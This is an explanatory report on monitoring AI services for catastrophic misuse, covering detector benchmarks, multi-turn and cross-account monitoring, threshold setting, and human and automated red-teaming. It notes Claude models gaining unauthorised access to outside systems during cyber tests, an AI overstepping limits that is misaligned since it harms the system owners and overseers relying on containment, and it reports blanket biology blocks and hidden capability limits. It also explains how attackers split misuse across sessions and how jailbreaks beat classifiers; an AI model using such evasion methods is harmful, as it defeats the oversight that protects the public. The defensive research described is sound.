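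Confirmed attempts at catastrophic misuse are scarce, and researchers don't share a benchmark that could stand in for them. Feng and colleagues describe their benchmark as the first to cover a diverse range of unseen failures, but none of its seven test sets is devoted to CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Johnston and colleagues say benchmarks closer to the intended task are needed to find out whether anomaly detection works in a real case. Teams also define "unseen" differently. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, for example, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on jailbreak strategies missing from the training data, but a new strategy may still be used to ask for a familiar kind of harm. They got their best results by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, on labelled jailbreaks.

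Normal traffic also changes. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, lists this among the limits of anomaly detection. A monitor needs a lot of past data to establish what is normal, and may work less well where behaviour varies naturally or with the seasons. An attacker can also change behaviour gradually enough to stay below the threshold for an alert. If a provider keeps updating its model of normal traffic to avoid false alarms, the attacker's activity may end up being counted as normal. The published tests mostly use fixed datasets, so they don't show how quickly a detector would go out of date.

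The evidence is thinnest at the very low false-positive rates that a large service needs. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.9999 over five attacks on one model that reads images and text. But an earlier paper on the same method, *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), chose its threshold using only about 100 safe inputs, so a single false alarm would be a false-positive rate of about 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues measured false alarms on 500 prompts from each collection of real users' conversations. Even if a detector had flagged none of the 500, its true false-positive rate could have been as high as 0.6%, which is twelve times the share of all traffic that Anthropic's live system flagged.

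## Misuse spread over many conversations, accounts or providers

A monitor can classify every exchange correctly and still miss misuse, because a harmful project can consist of exchanges that would each look ordinary in a student's or an engineer's history. Similarly, an auditor who checks invoices one at a time may find each in order and not notice that a supplier has charged three departments for the same work, which only comparing the invoices would reveal.

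Pieces of weak evidence can be much stronger together. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and a certain type of request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. One such request raises the odds that the user is an attacker to about two in a million. Ten from the same user double the odds ten times, to about one in a thousand.

That calculation treats the ten requests as independent evidence, which they rarely are. A virologist asks many virology questions because of their job, so the tenth question adds almost no evidence beyond the first. A monitor that multiplies the odds of misuse with every request will therefore overestimate them for legitimate specialists. Even without this mistake, odds of one in a thousand mean that nearly everyone the monitor flags is innocent.

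### Following a whole conversation

Monitoring a whole conversation requires little extra data, because a chatbot normally processes the earlier turns with each new message. The monitor can reread them, or carry forward a score or a compact memory, as the Iris Cyber Probe does in long coding sessions.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much the earlier turns of a conversation help in detecting misuse. They simulated sessions in which an AI agent works for a user. In 582 sessions the user's requests added up to a harmful goal, and 583 were harmless. With the threshold set to flag at most 10% of the harmless sessions, a language model caught 78.4% of the harmful ones when it read only the agent's latest message and 95.6% when it read the whole conversation.

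The whole-conversation monitor's timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues marked the part of each session between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal, then checked whether the first alert fell inside it. The whole-conversation monitor's first alert did so in only 17% of harmful sessions, and the best monitor's did in about 50%. Most of the mistimed alerts came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm. An early alert can still prevent harm, but a monitor that flags preparation will also flag researchers preparing legitimate work.

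The monitors also flagged many sessions in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step. With most of the language models tested, they flagged 28–48% of these sessions even when told to judge only the agent's actions. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms, which makes sense for a monitor that interrupts sessions, but a refused request for something dangerous is still useful evidence for a provider reviewing accounts.

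Giving a detector more of a conversation doesn't always help it catch misuse. Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, studied a detector that flags prompts whose gradients resemble those of known unsafe prompts. A prompt's gradient is the direction in which training on it would adjust the model's parameters. On 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, the detector did better when it scored each user message separately than when it scored them all together. Sheta and Masoudi think the harmless messages diluted the signal from the unsafe ones.

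*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) found that history also worsened Llama Guard 3's performance in five of six tests on complete exchanges. The table shows one of these tests alongside the other two comparisons. The monitors and data differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test conversations | Limit on false positives | Harmful conversations caught without history | Harmful conversations caught with history |
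| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated agent sessions | 10% | 78.4% | 95.6% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 10% | 50.8% | 32.0% |
| Jailbreaks generated by AI | 5% | 52.4% | 26.9% |

One likely reason for the difference is how each monitor combines the messages. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. Their detector turns each message into a list of numbers, and a second network models how the messages relate, returning to individual words where necessary. On 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of them jailbreaks, it caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the other conversations. When the team replaced the second network with a simple average of the lists, the detector caught 75.6% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the other conversations.

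The detector also beat Claude Opus 4.7, which caught 78.3% of the jailbreaks and flagged 5.8% of the harmless conversations. But Hu and colleagues, of the security company Zscaler, had trained their detector on 98,626 conversations with many of the same types of attack, while Claude was a general-purpose model. The detector reads only the latest 24 turns, so it would miss a pattern that develops over more turns. If one real conversation in 10,000 were a jailbreak, the detector's error rates would produce about 300 false alarms for every jailbreak it caught.

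Conf-Guard offers a statistical guarantee about missed attacks. It scores each turn and stops the conversation when the score crosses a threshold. To set the threshold, a developer collects n attack conversations and chooses the least strict value that stops at least (n + 1)γ of them in time, where γ is the share of attacks the developer wants to stop. With 99 attacks and γ at 95%, the threshold must stop at least 95 of them. Conf-Guard then has at least a 95% probability of stopping a new attack in time, if that attack comes from the same pool as the collected ones.

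The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a monitor can satisfy it by stopping every conversation. With fewer than 19 collected attacks, stopping every conversation is the only way to guarantee catching 95% of attacks. When Zhang and colleagues allowed Conf-Guard to stop 5% of harmless conversations, it missed 3.4% of the attacks in one AI-generated test set. In a test with attacks written by people and harmless conversations from real users, it missed 47.2%. On types of attack missing from the collection, the guarantee usually held but sometimes failed. Real attackers can invent new techniques, so a provider shouldn't rely on the promised percentage.

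Thresholds set on synthetic conversations can also flag too many harmless real ones. One threshold that Sheta and Masoudi tested flagged 8.7% of harmless synthetic conversations and 90.9% of harmless real ones.

### Reviewing an account's history

Someone may work on a project over weeks of separate conversations, which a conversation-level monitor treats as unrelated. The provider can connect them only if it stores them, or at least their scores and short summaries, under the user's account. Users lose more privacy the longer it keeps these records.

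A user's history can clear them as well as incriminate them. An alarming question is easier to explain if it follows months of ordinary laboratory work. Similarly, extra context cleared the people whom Anthropic's nuclear classifier had flagged for discussing the news.

False alarms can add up against specialists. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 of a toxicologist's questions, and the provider reviews any account with three flags. At ten questions a week, the toxicologist would reach three flags after about six years on average. A colleague who sends 1,000 automated queries a week would reach three flags in about three weeks. The provider could use the share of flagged queries instead of the count, but then a few serious requests might not stand out among thousands of ordinary ones. Several people may also share an account, for example when a company sends all its customers' questions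 through a single one.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows that investigations of sustained activity find misuse. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some by suspected state-sponsored groups. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how much misuse the company missed or how many innocent accounts it examined.

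### Linking related accounts

Reviewing one account is not enough if the misuse is spread over several. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) cites the intrusion campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers presented their work as small, innocent-looking tasks, and Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

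Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this while requests are still arriving. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into an embedding and compares it with the average embedding of each existing group of requests, drawn from all users. The request joins the closest group or, if none is close enough, starts a new one. The system keeps the most suspicious requests in each group. If a new request is suspicious enough, or its group contains enough evidence from different sessions, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to block the new one. Few requests reach this last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

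The team tested the monitor on simulated attack campaigns hidden in records of coding agents and web chats. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor blocked at least one harmful request.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linking accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
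| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linking accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking accounts helped, but both monitors caught fewer campaigns as harmless traffic increased, and a real service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues also report that the advantage of linking accounts shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large. For a large provider, 1.47% of harmless conversations is far too many to block, so it might be better to use the links to choose cases for human review.

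Six red-teamers with full access to the monitor attacked it for two months. They found that it sometimes put related requests in different groups, and that ambiguous examples stayed in its memory too long and caused false alarms. The team changed the design to reduce both problems. The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, although it wasn't built to, because the red-teamers reused variants of the same attack across accounts.

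This type of monitor has to store suspicious material from many users and compare everyone's new requests with it. Similar requests don't prove that people are working together, since students on the same security course could easily send nearly identical ones in the same week. Identity checks would give better evidence of who is behind an account, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that people can get past them with stolen identities, and that they may exclude legitimate users who need to remain anonymous.

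### Sharing information between companies

If someone uses models from two companies, each company has only part of the record. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary information-sharing agreement from March 2025 between the Forum's members, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, including possible attackers and technical signs of an attack; and dangerous capabilities. The companies may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including improving systems that detect misuse.

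According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and have used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. Neither document gives figures for how much this improved detection, or explains whether a ban at one company leads the others to check for the same person. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from the operations it disrupted with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

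A company can share a jailbreak without revealing anything about the user, and the recipient can test the jailbreak on its own monitor. Sharing a suspect's identity is riskier. If one company flags an innocent user by mistake, every other provider could also treat that user as a suspect, perhaps without access to the conversations that led to the flag. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. The agreement covers only six companies so far, although the forum plans a trial with other leading developers.

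### Redwood Research's case for monitoring and bans

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that a provider could manage misuse even if people can jailbreak its models. For biology, it proposes a separate service that requires identification, such as a passport. Several different monitors would check each query and response, and experts would read the most suspicious ones. If they found evidence of bioterrorism, the provider would ban the user permanently and refer the case to the FBI.

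The argument depends on an attacker needing many queries. If the monitors catch each harmful query with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of n queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Redwood's example, monitors catch only 5% of harmful queries and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones. If an attack takes 100 queries, the chance of catching the attacker by the last one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A monitor with 5% recall could therefore be enough if one detection ends the user's access, although a model that refused only 5% of harmful queries would be almost useless.

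However, the formula assumes that every harmful query has a separate 5% chance of detection. If an attacker finds a disguise that the monitors never recognise, sending 100 queries is no riskier for the attacker than sending one. Redwood Research hopes that attackers would get caught while looking for such a disguise. Anthropic's red-teaming gives this hope some support, since people made about 198,000 attempts on its final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. A user facing bans would get far fewer attempts, although an attacker could practise on other models first. The formula also assumes that the expert who reads a flagged query recognises the danger.

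The number of queries matters just as much. If ten good answers were enough, the same monitors would catch the attacker only 40% of the time. Redwood Research doubts that so few answers would help much with a biological weapon, but acknowledges that this might be a key point of disagreement.

Having many attackers would also be a problem. If 200 people each needed 100 queries, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. Redwood proposes shutting the service down or strengthening the monitors once more than three investigations into attempted bioweapon construction are open. This works only if the provider catches those people before someone else succeeds.

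Some legitimate users would also trigger reviews. If false alarms were spread evenly, a scientist who sent 1,000 harmless queries would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one. Redwood's plan requires a person to confirm the evidence before a ban, which should protect most of these users but gives the reviewers a lot to read.

For cybercrime, Redwood assumes that AI mainly makes hacking cheaper, so serious damage would take a very large number of queries. It suggests that a provider trying to keep damage below $100 million might only need to keep the number of harmful queries below about 100,000. That implies about $1,000 of damage per query, which may be too low for models that can work for hours or days on one instruction. With such models, a provider would have to count the agent's actions as well as the user's messages, and stop a dangerous session before it finished.

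### When users can run the model themselves

Redwood's plan doesn't cover models with public weights, and neither do the other methods in this section unless the model's traffic passes through a company that monitors it. For example, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which the model's safeguards didn't block offensive cyber work.

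One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one could be harder to attack.

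Moonshot or any other company that hosts Kimi K3 can add a monitor, keep account histories and ban users. Anyone who runs their own copy decides whether to use a monitor, and an attacker has no reason to. Moonshot has no account to ban in that case and can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

Monitoring the leading closed models is still worthwhile because they can give an attacker help that open models can't. But the institutes tested the US models with safeguards disabled to measure their full capability. With safeguards on, an attacker might get more practical help from Kimi K3, even though it is weaker. Open models are also improving. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyber work in June 2026, reached only step 11 on average in the same test.

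## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the monitor

A provider has to decide what score should raise an alert on the traffic that does pass through its servers. Catastrophic misuse is so rare that false alarms will outnumber real cases at almost any threshold a provider would consider, so the choice depends largely on how many alerts it can review.

### Ten dangerous exchanges in ten million

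Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges, of which 10 are dangerous. (These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real base rate.) Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. It catches 9 of the 10 dangerous exchanges, but it also flags about 5,000 of the other 9,999,990. Precision is therefore 9 out of about 5,009, or 0.18%.

Now suppose a second review, by a better classifier or a person, keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones.

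| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All exchanges | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | about 5,000 | 0.18% |
| Kept by the second review | about 8 | about 50 | 14% |

About 58 alerts remain, and roughly one in seven is real. But using both steps lowers recall to 81% (90% of 90%), so about two in ten dangerous exchanges get through instead of one in ten.

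When a step flags an exchange, the odds that the exchange is dangerous are multiplied by the step's recall divided by its false-positive rate. For the monitor, this ratio is 0.9/0.0005, or 1,800, which raises the odds from one in a million to 1,800 in a million. Perfect recall would raise the monitor's precision only from 0.18% to 0.20%, while a tenfold cut in its false-positive rate would raise it to about 1.8%. For half of its alerts to be real without a second review, the monitor could raise only nine false alarms in 10 million exchanges.

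The calculation assumes that the second review's errors are independent of the first's, so a reviewer that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary harmless exchanges must also wrongly flag only 1% of the harmless exchanges that the monitor wrongly flagged. Those are likely to be the confusing ones, such as a virologist's questions about a dangerous virus. If the second review kept 10% of the false alarms, about 500 would remain and precision would be only 1.6%. However, if the same dangerous exchanges are easy for both steps to recognise, the second will lose fewer true alerts than the calculation assumes.

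In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the second stage kept fewer than 1% of the live exchanges that the probe passed to it, so the 1% in the example is plausible. But that probe passed on 5.5% of all traffic, much of it probably easy to clear. A stricter first stage would pass on fewer but harder cases.

### Choosing a threshold from harmless data

A developer can set a threshold without any harmful examples. The developer runs the monitor on many conversations that it believes are harmless, then picks a score that only the share it is willing to flag will exceed. With 10,000 conversations and a limit of 0.1%, the monitor may flag ten, so the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score.

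Only ten conversations scored above this threshold, so the true false-positive rate on similar conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Stricter limits need much larger samples. At a limit of 0.005%, it would take 200,000 harmless conversations to put ten above the threshold.

A larger sample doesn't help if live traffic differs from the sample. Anthropic set the thresholds for two of the systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The system with separate input and output classifiers flagged 0.073% of live traffic, nearly twice the exchange classifier's 0.038%.

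Both live rates were below the target, which is good for users, but Anthropic could have lowered the thresholds and caught more attacks while still flagging less than 0.1% of traffic. A monitor can also flag more than intended, as with the Iris Cyber Probe, whose false-positive rate ranged from 0.56% to 19.30% across data sources at one fixed setting.

A provider can reduce this problem by resetting the threshold on its own traffic, but the overall error rate can still be low when the rate for a small group of users is high. If virology made up 0.1% of exchanges and the monitor wrongly flagged a fifth of them, the overall flag rate would rise by only 0.02 percentage points, yet virologists would find the service nearly unusable. A provider needs to check false alarms separately for the professions most likely to trigger them.

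### What a flag rate leaves out

In the example, the monitor flagged 5,009 of 10 million exchanges, a flag rate of 0.0501%. Its false-positive rate was 0.05%. The two rates are nearly equal only because dangerous exchanges are rare. If a group of attackers sent thousands of requests in one week, the flag rate would rise even if the false-positive rate stayed the same. The flag rate would also rise if a university's biology department signed up. Someone has to read the alerts to find out why the rate rose.

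Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, so its false-positive rate there was at most about 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't show how much misuse the system caught, because flagging one exchange in 2,000 at random would give the same rate and catch almost no misuse.

Flag rates from different systems are also hard to compare unless developers set the thresholds the same way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% reported for the original system. But when Anthropic rebuilt the older design and set its thresholds on WildChat, the rebuilt system flagged only 0.073% of live traffic. So most of the apparent improvement must have come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds or training.

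### Estimating recall when nobody knows what was missed

The one dangerous exchange that the example monitor missed is among 9,994,991 that raised no alert. A reviewer who read 10,000 of these at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Even a reviewer who read them all might not recognise it. Providers therefore can't measure recall directly on live traffic and have to use substitutes.

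One substitute is to compare the monitor with a stronger one. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

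On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. If the classifier found only 80% of the truly harmful conversations and self-assessment caught 78% of those, self-assessment's true recall could be anywhere from about 62% to 82%, depending on how many of the other 20% it caught. The "potentially harmful" category is also much broader than catastrophic misuse, since it includes anything that may violate Anthropic's usage policy.

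Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. This finding doesn't show what share of real cases those older methods missed.

Another substitute is to search old records again, more broadly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These were failures by the models and the test setup, not misuse by users, but finding them also meant looking for a few events in an enormous record. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The scan left out some transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them.

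Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to measure recall well, because a search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

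A misuse monitor can fail because of which transcripts it covers, as the initial scan did. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Testing the classifiers' accuracy would not have revealed this, because such tests only cover traffic that reaches the classifiers. A provider also needs to check that each product and internal service sends its traffic to the monitor.

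### Held-out examples, replays and shadow running

The easiest test to run uses held-out examples, which are labelled examples that the developer kept out of training. It can show whether the monitor has learned to apply the labels to new examples of the same kind, and it can readily be repeated for each new version. The result is less reliable if the labels are inaccurate or the examples cover a narrow range, and less precise if the test set is small. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful examples, its true recall on similar ones could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%.

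Attempts by one red-teamer tend to resemble each other, so a random split of the data would put near-copies of training examples in the test set. In its probe experiments, Anthropic avoided this by testing only on exchanges from people whose work it had not used in training.

Those experiments were replays, in which a developer runs recorded attacks through a new monitor. A replay can show whether an update fixes known weaknesses without bringing back old ones, and it allows a fair comparison because every monitor is tested on the same attacks. But, as with the replay of Shade's attacks on the Iris probe, the attackers can't adapt to the new monitor.

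The scoring can also make a monitor look better than it is. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts an attack as stopped if the classifier raises a flag at any point in the answer. The paper acknowledges that this may underestimate how many attacks succeed, presumably because a late flag can come after the user has seen something harmful.

Shadow running, which blocks nothing, can measure the flag rate on live traffic and how much computing the monitor uses, as well as precision if reviewers read the alerts. It can't measure recall, for the reasons above, or show how people would react to being blocked. The flag rate might also be higher during term than in Anthropic's trial, which covered December 2025, when many students and scientists were probably on holiday for part of the month.

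### Paying people to break the monitor

Human red-teaming tests a monitor against people who can learn from each failure. A success proves that a weakness exists and gives an upper limit on the effort needed to find it. If nobody succeeds, the test shows only that these people did not get through with the time and rewards offered.

Rewards affect what people look for. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the February 2025 challenge offered $20,000 to the first participant who passed all eight levels with one strategy, $10,000 to the first who did so with several, and nothing for a strategy that worked on only six levels.

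Human red-teaming is also slow, and the monitor may change before the testing is finished. The large-scale human red-teaming results in Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards came from earlier versions of the classifiers. Anthropic tested the pre-release versions with automated evaluations and further red-teaming, including a bug bounty.

As classifiers have improved, people have found serious weaknesses less often. Anthropic's November 2026 post *Strengthening our safeguards with frontier automated red-teaming* gives several examples, and a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), describes them in detail. In one bounty on the biological weapons classifiers, participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. In a cybersecurity test, two outside expert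 teams spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

These results could mean that the classifiers had become very hard to beat, or only that people had become too slow to test them properly. Anthropic's automated tests suggest that the second is much of the explanation.

### Automated red-teaming

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 security challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although manual attackers were sometimes faster on problems that needed creativity. Only 5.2% of the participants used automation, and they may have been more skilled, so the tools may not explain the whole gap.

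Automated testing can also cover many more requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, whereas Anthropic's bounties used eight questions. A broad test can reveal a category that the policy overlooked, but testers can attack each question much more persistently when there are only a few.

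Anthropic's system, Anvil, takes the narrow approach. It runs many copies of Claude in parallel, each attacking a protected model and adjusting to its replies. The table compares Anvil with human red-teamers, using the figures in 智东西. The last row covers attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic also uses classifiers against these attempts, though they are not catastrophic misuse.

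| Test | Human red-teamers | Anvil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons: 8 questions, 3 generations of classifiers | Weeks of work per bounty | More severe jailbreaks in 23 of 24 combinations, equal in 1; significant harmful information within 24–48 hours |
| Cyberattacks: 24 combinations of task and model | 2 valid successes in 22 attempted combinations | Success in all 24, each within 0.5–3.5 hours |
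| Extracting hidden reasoning | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

The human cyber teams reported 11 successes. Anthropic rejected nine because the teams used another model with weaker safeguards, or none, for part of the work. Excluding these cases makes sense for measuring how well the protected model's safeguards work, but they are still relevant to the overall risk because a real attacker could also use several models.

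Anvil had some advantages over an outside attacker. 智东西 says that Anthropic's previous automated system lacked tools for probing the classifiers' scores, which implies that Anvil has them. Anvil's copies of Claude also ran with their own safeguards off. When Anthropic turned those safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of the sessions, 85% of them at the first request. An outsider would have trouble running such attacks with a public version of Claude, and would probably have to use a weaker open model. Anvil generally works better with a stronger underlying model, though, so this protection will weaken as open models improve.

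The safeguards still increased the number of messages an attack took, by up to 28-fold. Most cyber tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without safeguards and 1,000 to 10,000 with them. This strengthens Redwood Research's case for reviewing accounts and banning attackers.

People still found kinds of attack that Anvil did not. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of people's and Anvil's attempts on the biological classifiers into 54 types of strategy. Both found 30 of the types, only people found 18, and only Anvil found 6. Anvil's unique strategies had a higher median score (0.65 against 0.38), but a developer that used only Anvil would have missed a third of the types.

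According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to match its bounty participants by January 2027. It declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties run between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, but it had little reason to exaggerate how easily its classifiers could be beaten. The weaknesses Anvil found are therefore more convincing than a company's claim that its safeguards had held.

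### Three tests of the same kind of monitor

Anthropic also used Anvil while improving its classifiers against the extraction of hidden reasoning, and measured the improvement in three ways. 智东西 reports the following results for earlier and later versions.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded attacks missed in replay | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
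| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in live traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in live traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All three measures improved, but by very different amounts. Judged by the replay, the classifiers became nearly 80 times better at stopping attacks, but when Anvil could adapt, it needed only three to three and a half times as many requests. A provider that relied on the replay would greatly overestimate how much harder it had become for a persistent attacker to succeed.

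The live figures are closer to what a provider wants to know, but Anthropic introduced other protections during the same period and doesn't attribute the whole fall to this work. The figures also presumably cover only attempts that Anthropic recognised. An extraction that nobody noticed would not count as a success, so even 0% doesn't prove that the attacks had stopped.

For routine testing, Anthropic keeps a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that worked before, and runs them against each new version. This cuts the evaluation from about a day to three hours while still ranking the versions in the same order. The library is useful for choosing between versions, but a new kind of attack could change the ranking.

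### Testing by governments and other outsiders

Outside evaluators don't depend on the monitor's success, and some know things the developer doesn't. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says government teams bring expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. Anthropic gave them access at several stages of development, including access to early classifiers and their scores. This lets the testers find weaknesses before release, but it also gives them an advantage over ordinary users, as with OpenAI's monitor.

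UK AISI reports that an automated attack it developed succeeded against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Both companies had already tested their systems extensively, so outside testing can evidently find weaknesses that a developer's own tests miss. The result is also a reason not to rely on a classifier alone, particularly since the same approach worked on both companies' systems.

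If a developer publishes its monitor, outsiders can test it separately from the model. When the AI company Mistral released a safety classifier called Shieldstral without reporting its performance on major biosecurity tasks, LatchBio adapted its own benchmark to test such classifiers directly.

Results from different evaluators remain hard to compare. One evaluator may count any forbidden answer as a successful jailbreak, while another may require detailed answers to most of a set of questions. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks because developers and governments had not agreed on one. Until they adopt a common scale, readers can't tell which system is safer when one evaluator reports one universal jailbreak and another reports seven.

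## What happens after an alert

If the provider in the invented example of ten million exchanges closed an account after every alert, it would ban hundreds of innocent people for every attacker. Providers therefore tend to start with responses that are quick and easy to undo, and save harsher ones for cases someone has examined. SC Media, a security news site, quotes OpenAI as saying the company may block an output, send the prompt to a safer or less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement.

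### Steering, stopping or rerouting the answer

The mildest response is to let the model answer but steer it away from anything dangerous, for example by having it leave out practical details. The steering happens as the model writes, so it doesn't have to delay the answer. If the alert was mistaken, the user gets a worse answer and may rely on it without knowing that the model was steered.

Anthropic tried hidden steering in June 2026, though for requests about developing advanced AI rather than weapons. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the safety documentation for Claude Fable 5 described limits on its effectiveness that were "not visible to the user". Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, an open-models researcher, called the secrecy "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic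 researcher, complained that the limits would hamper AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The day after the release, Anthropic apologised, said it had made the wrong trade-off, and promised to make the limits visible.

Secrecy helps against attackers, who can learn from a visible block which attempts set off the monitor. But legitimate users can't complain about a false alarm they never notice, so the provider loses one of its few ways to find its mistakes.

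Stopping the answer also takes effect within moments, and the user can see that it was stopped. A user blocked by mistake loses a single answer in a chat, but more than that in a long coding session.

The third option is to pass the request to a less capable model. Anthropic did this openly for biology and cybersecurity when it released Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's own apps sent flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log but not in the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task.

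Rerouting a flagged request to a weaker model is less disruptive than blocking it, because a student with a harmless question still gets an answer. But it is only as safe as the weaker model, which may need its own monitor.

### Complaints about the biology blocks

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general release by weeks or months. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before the launch, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

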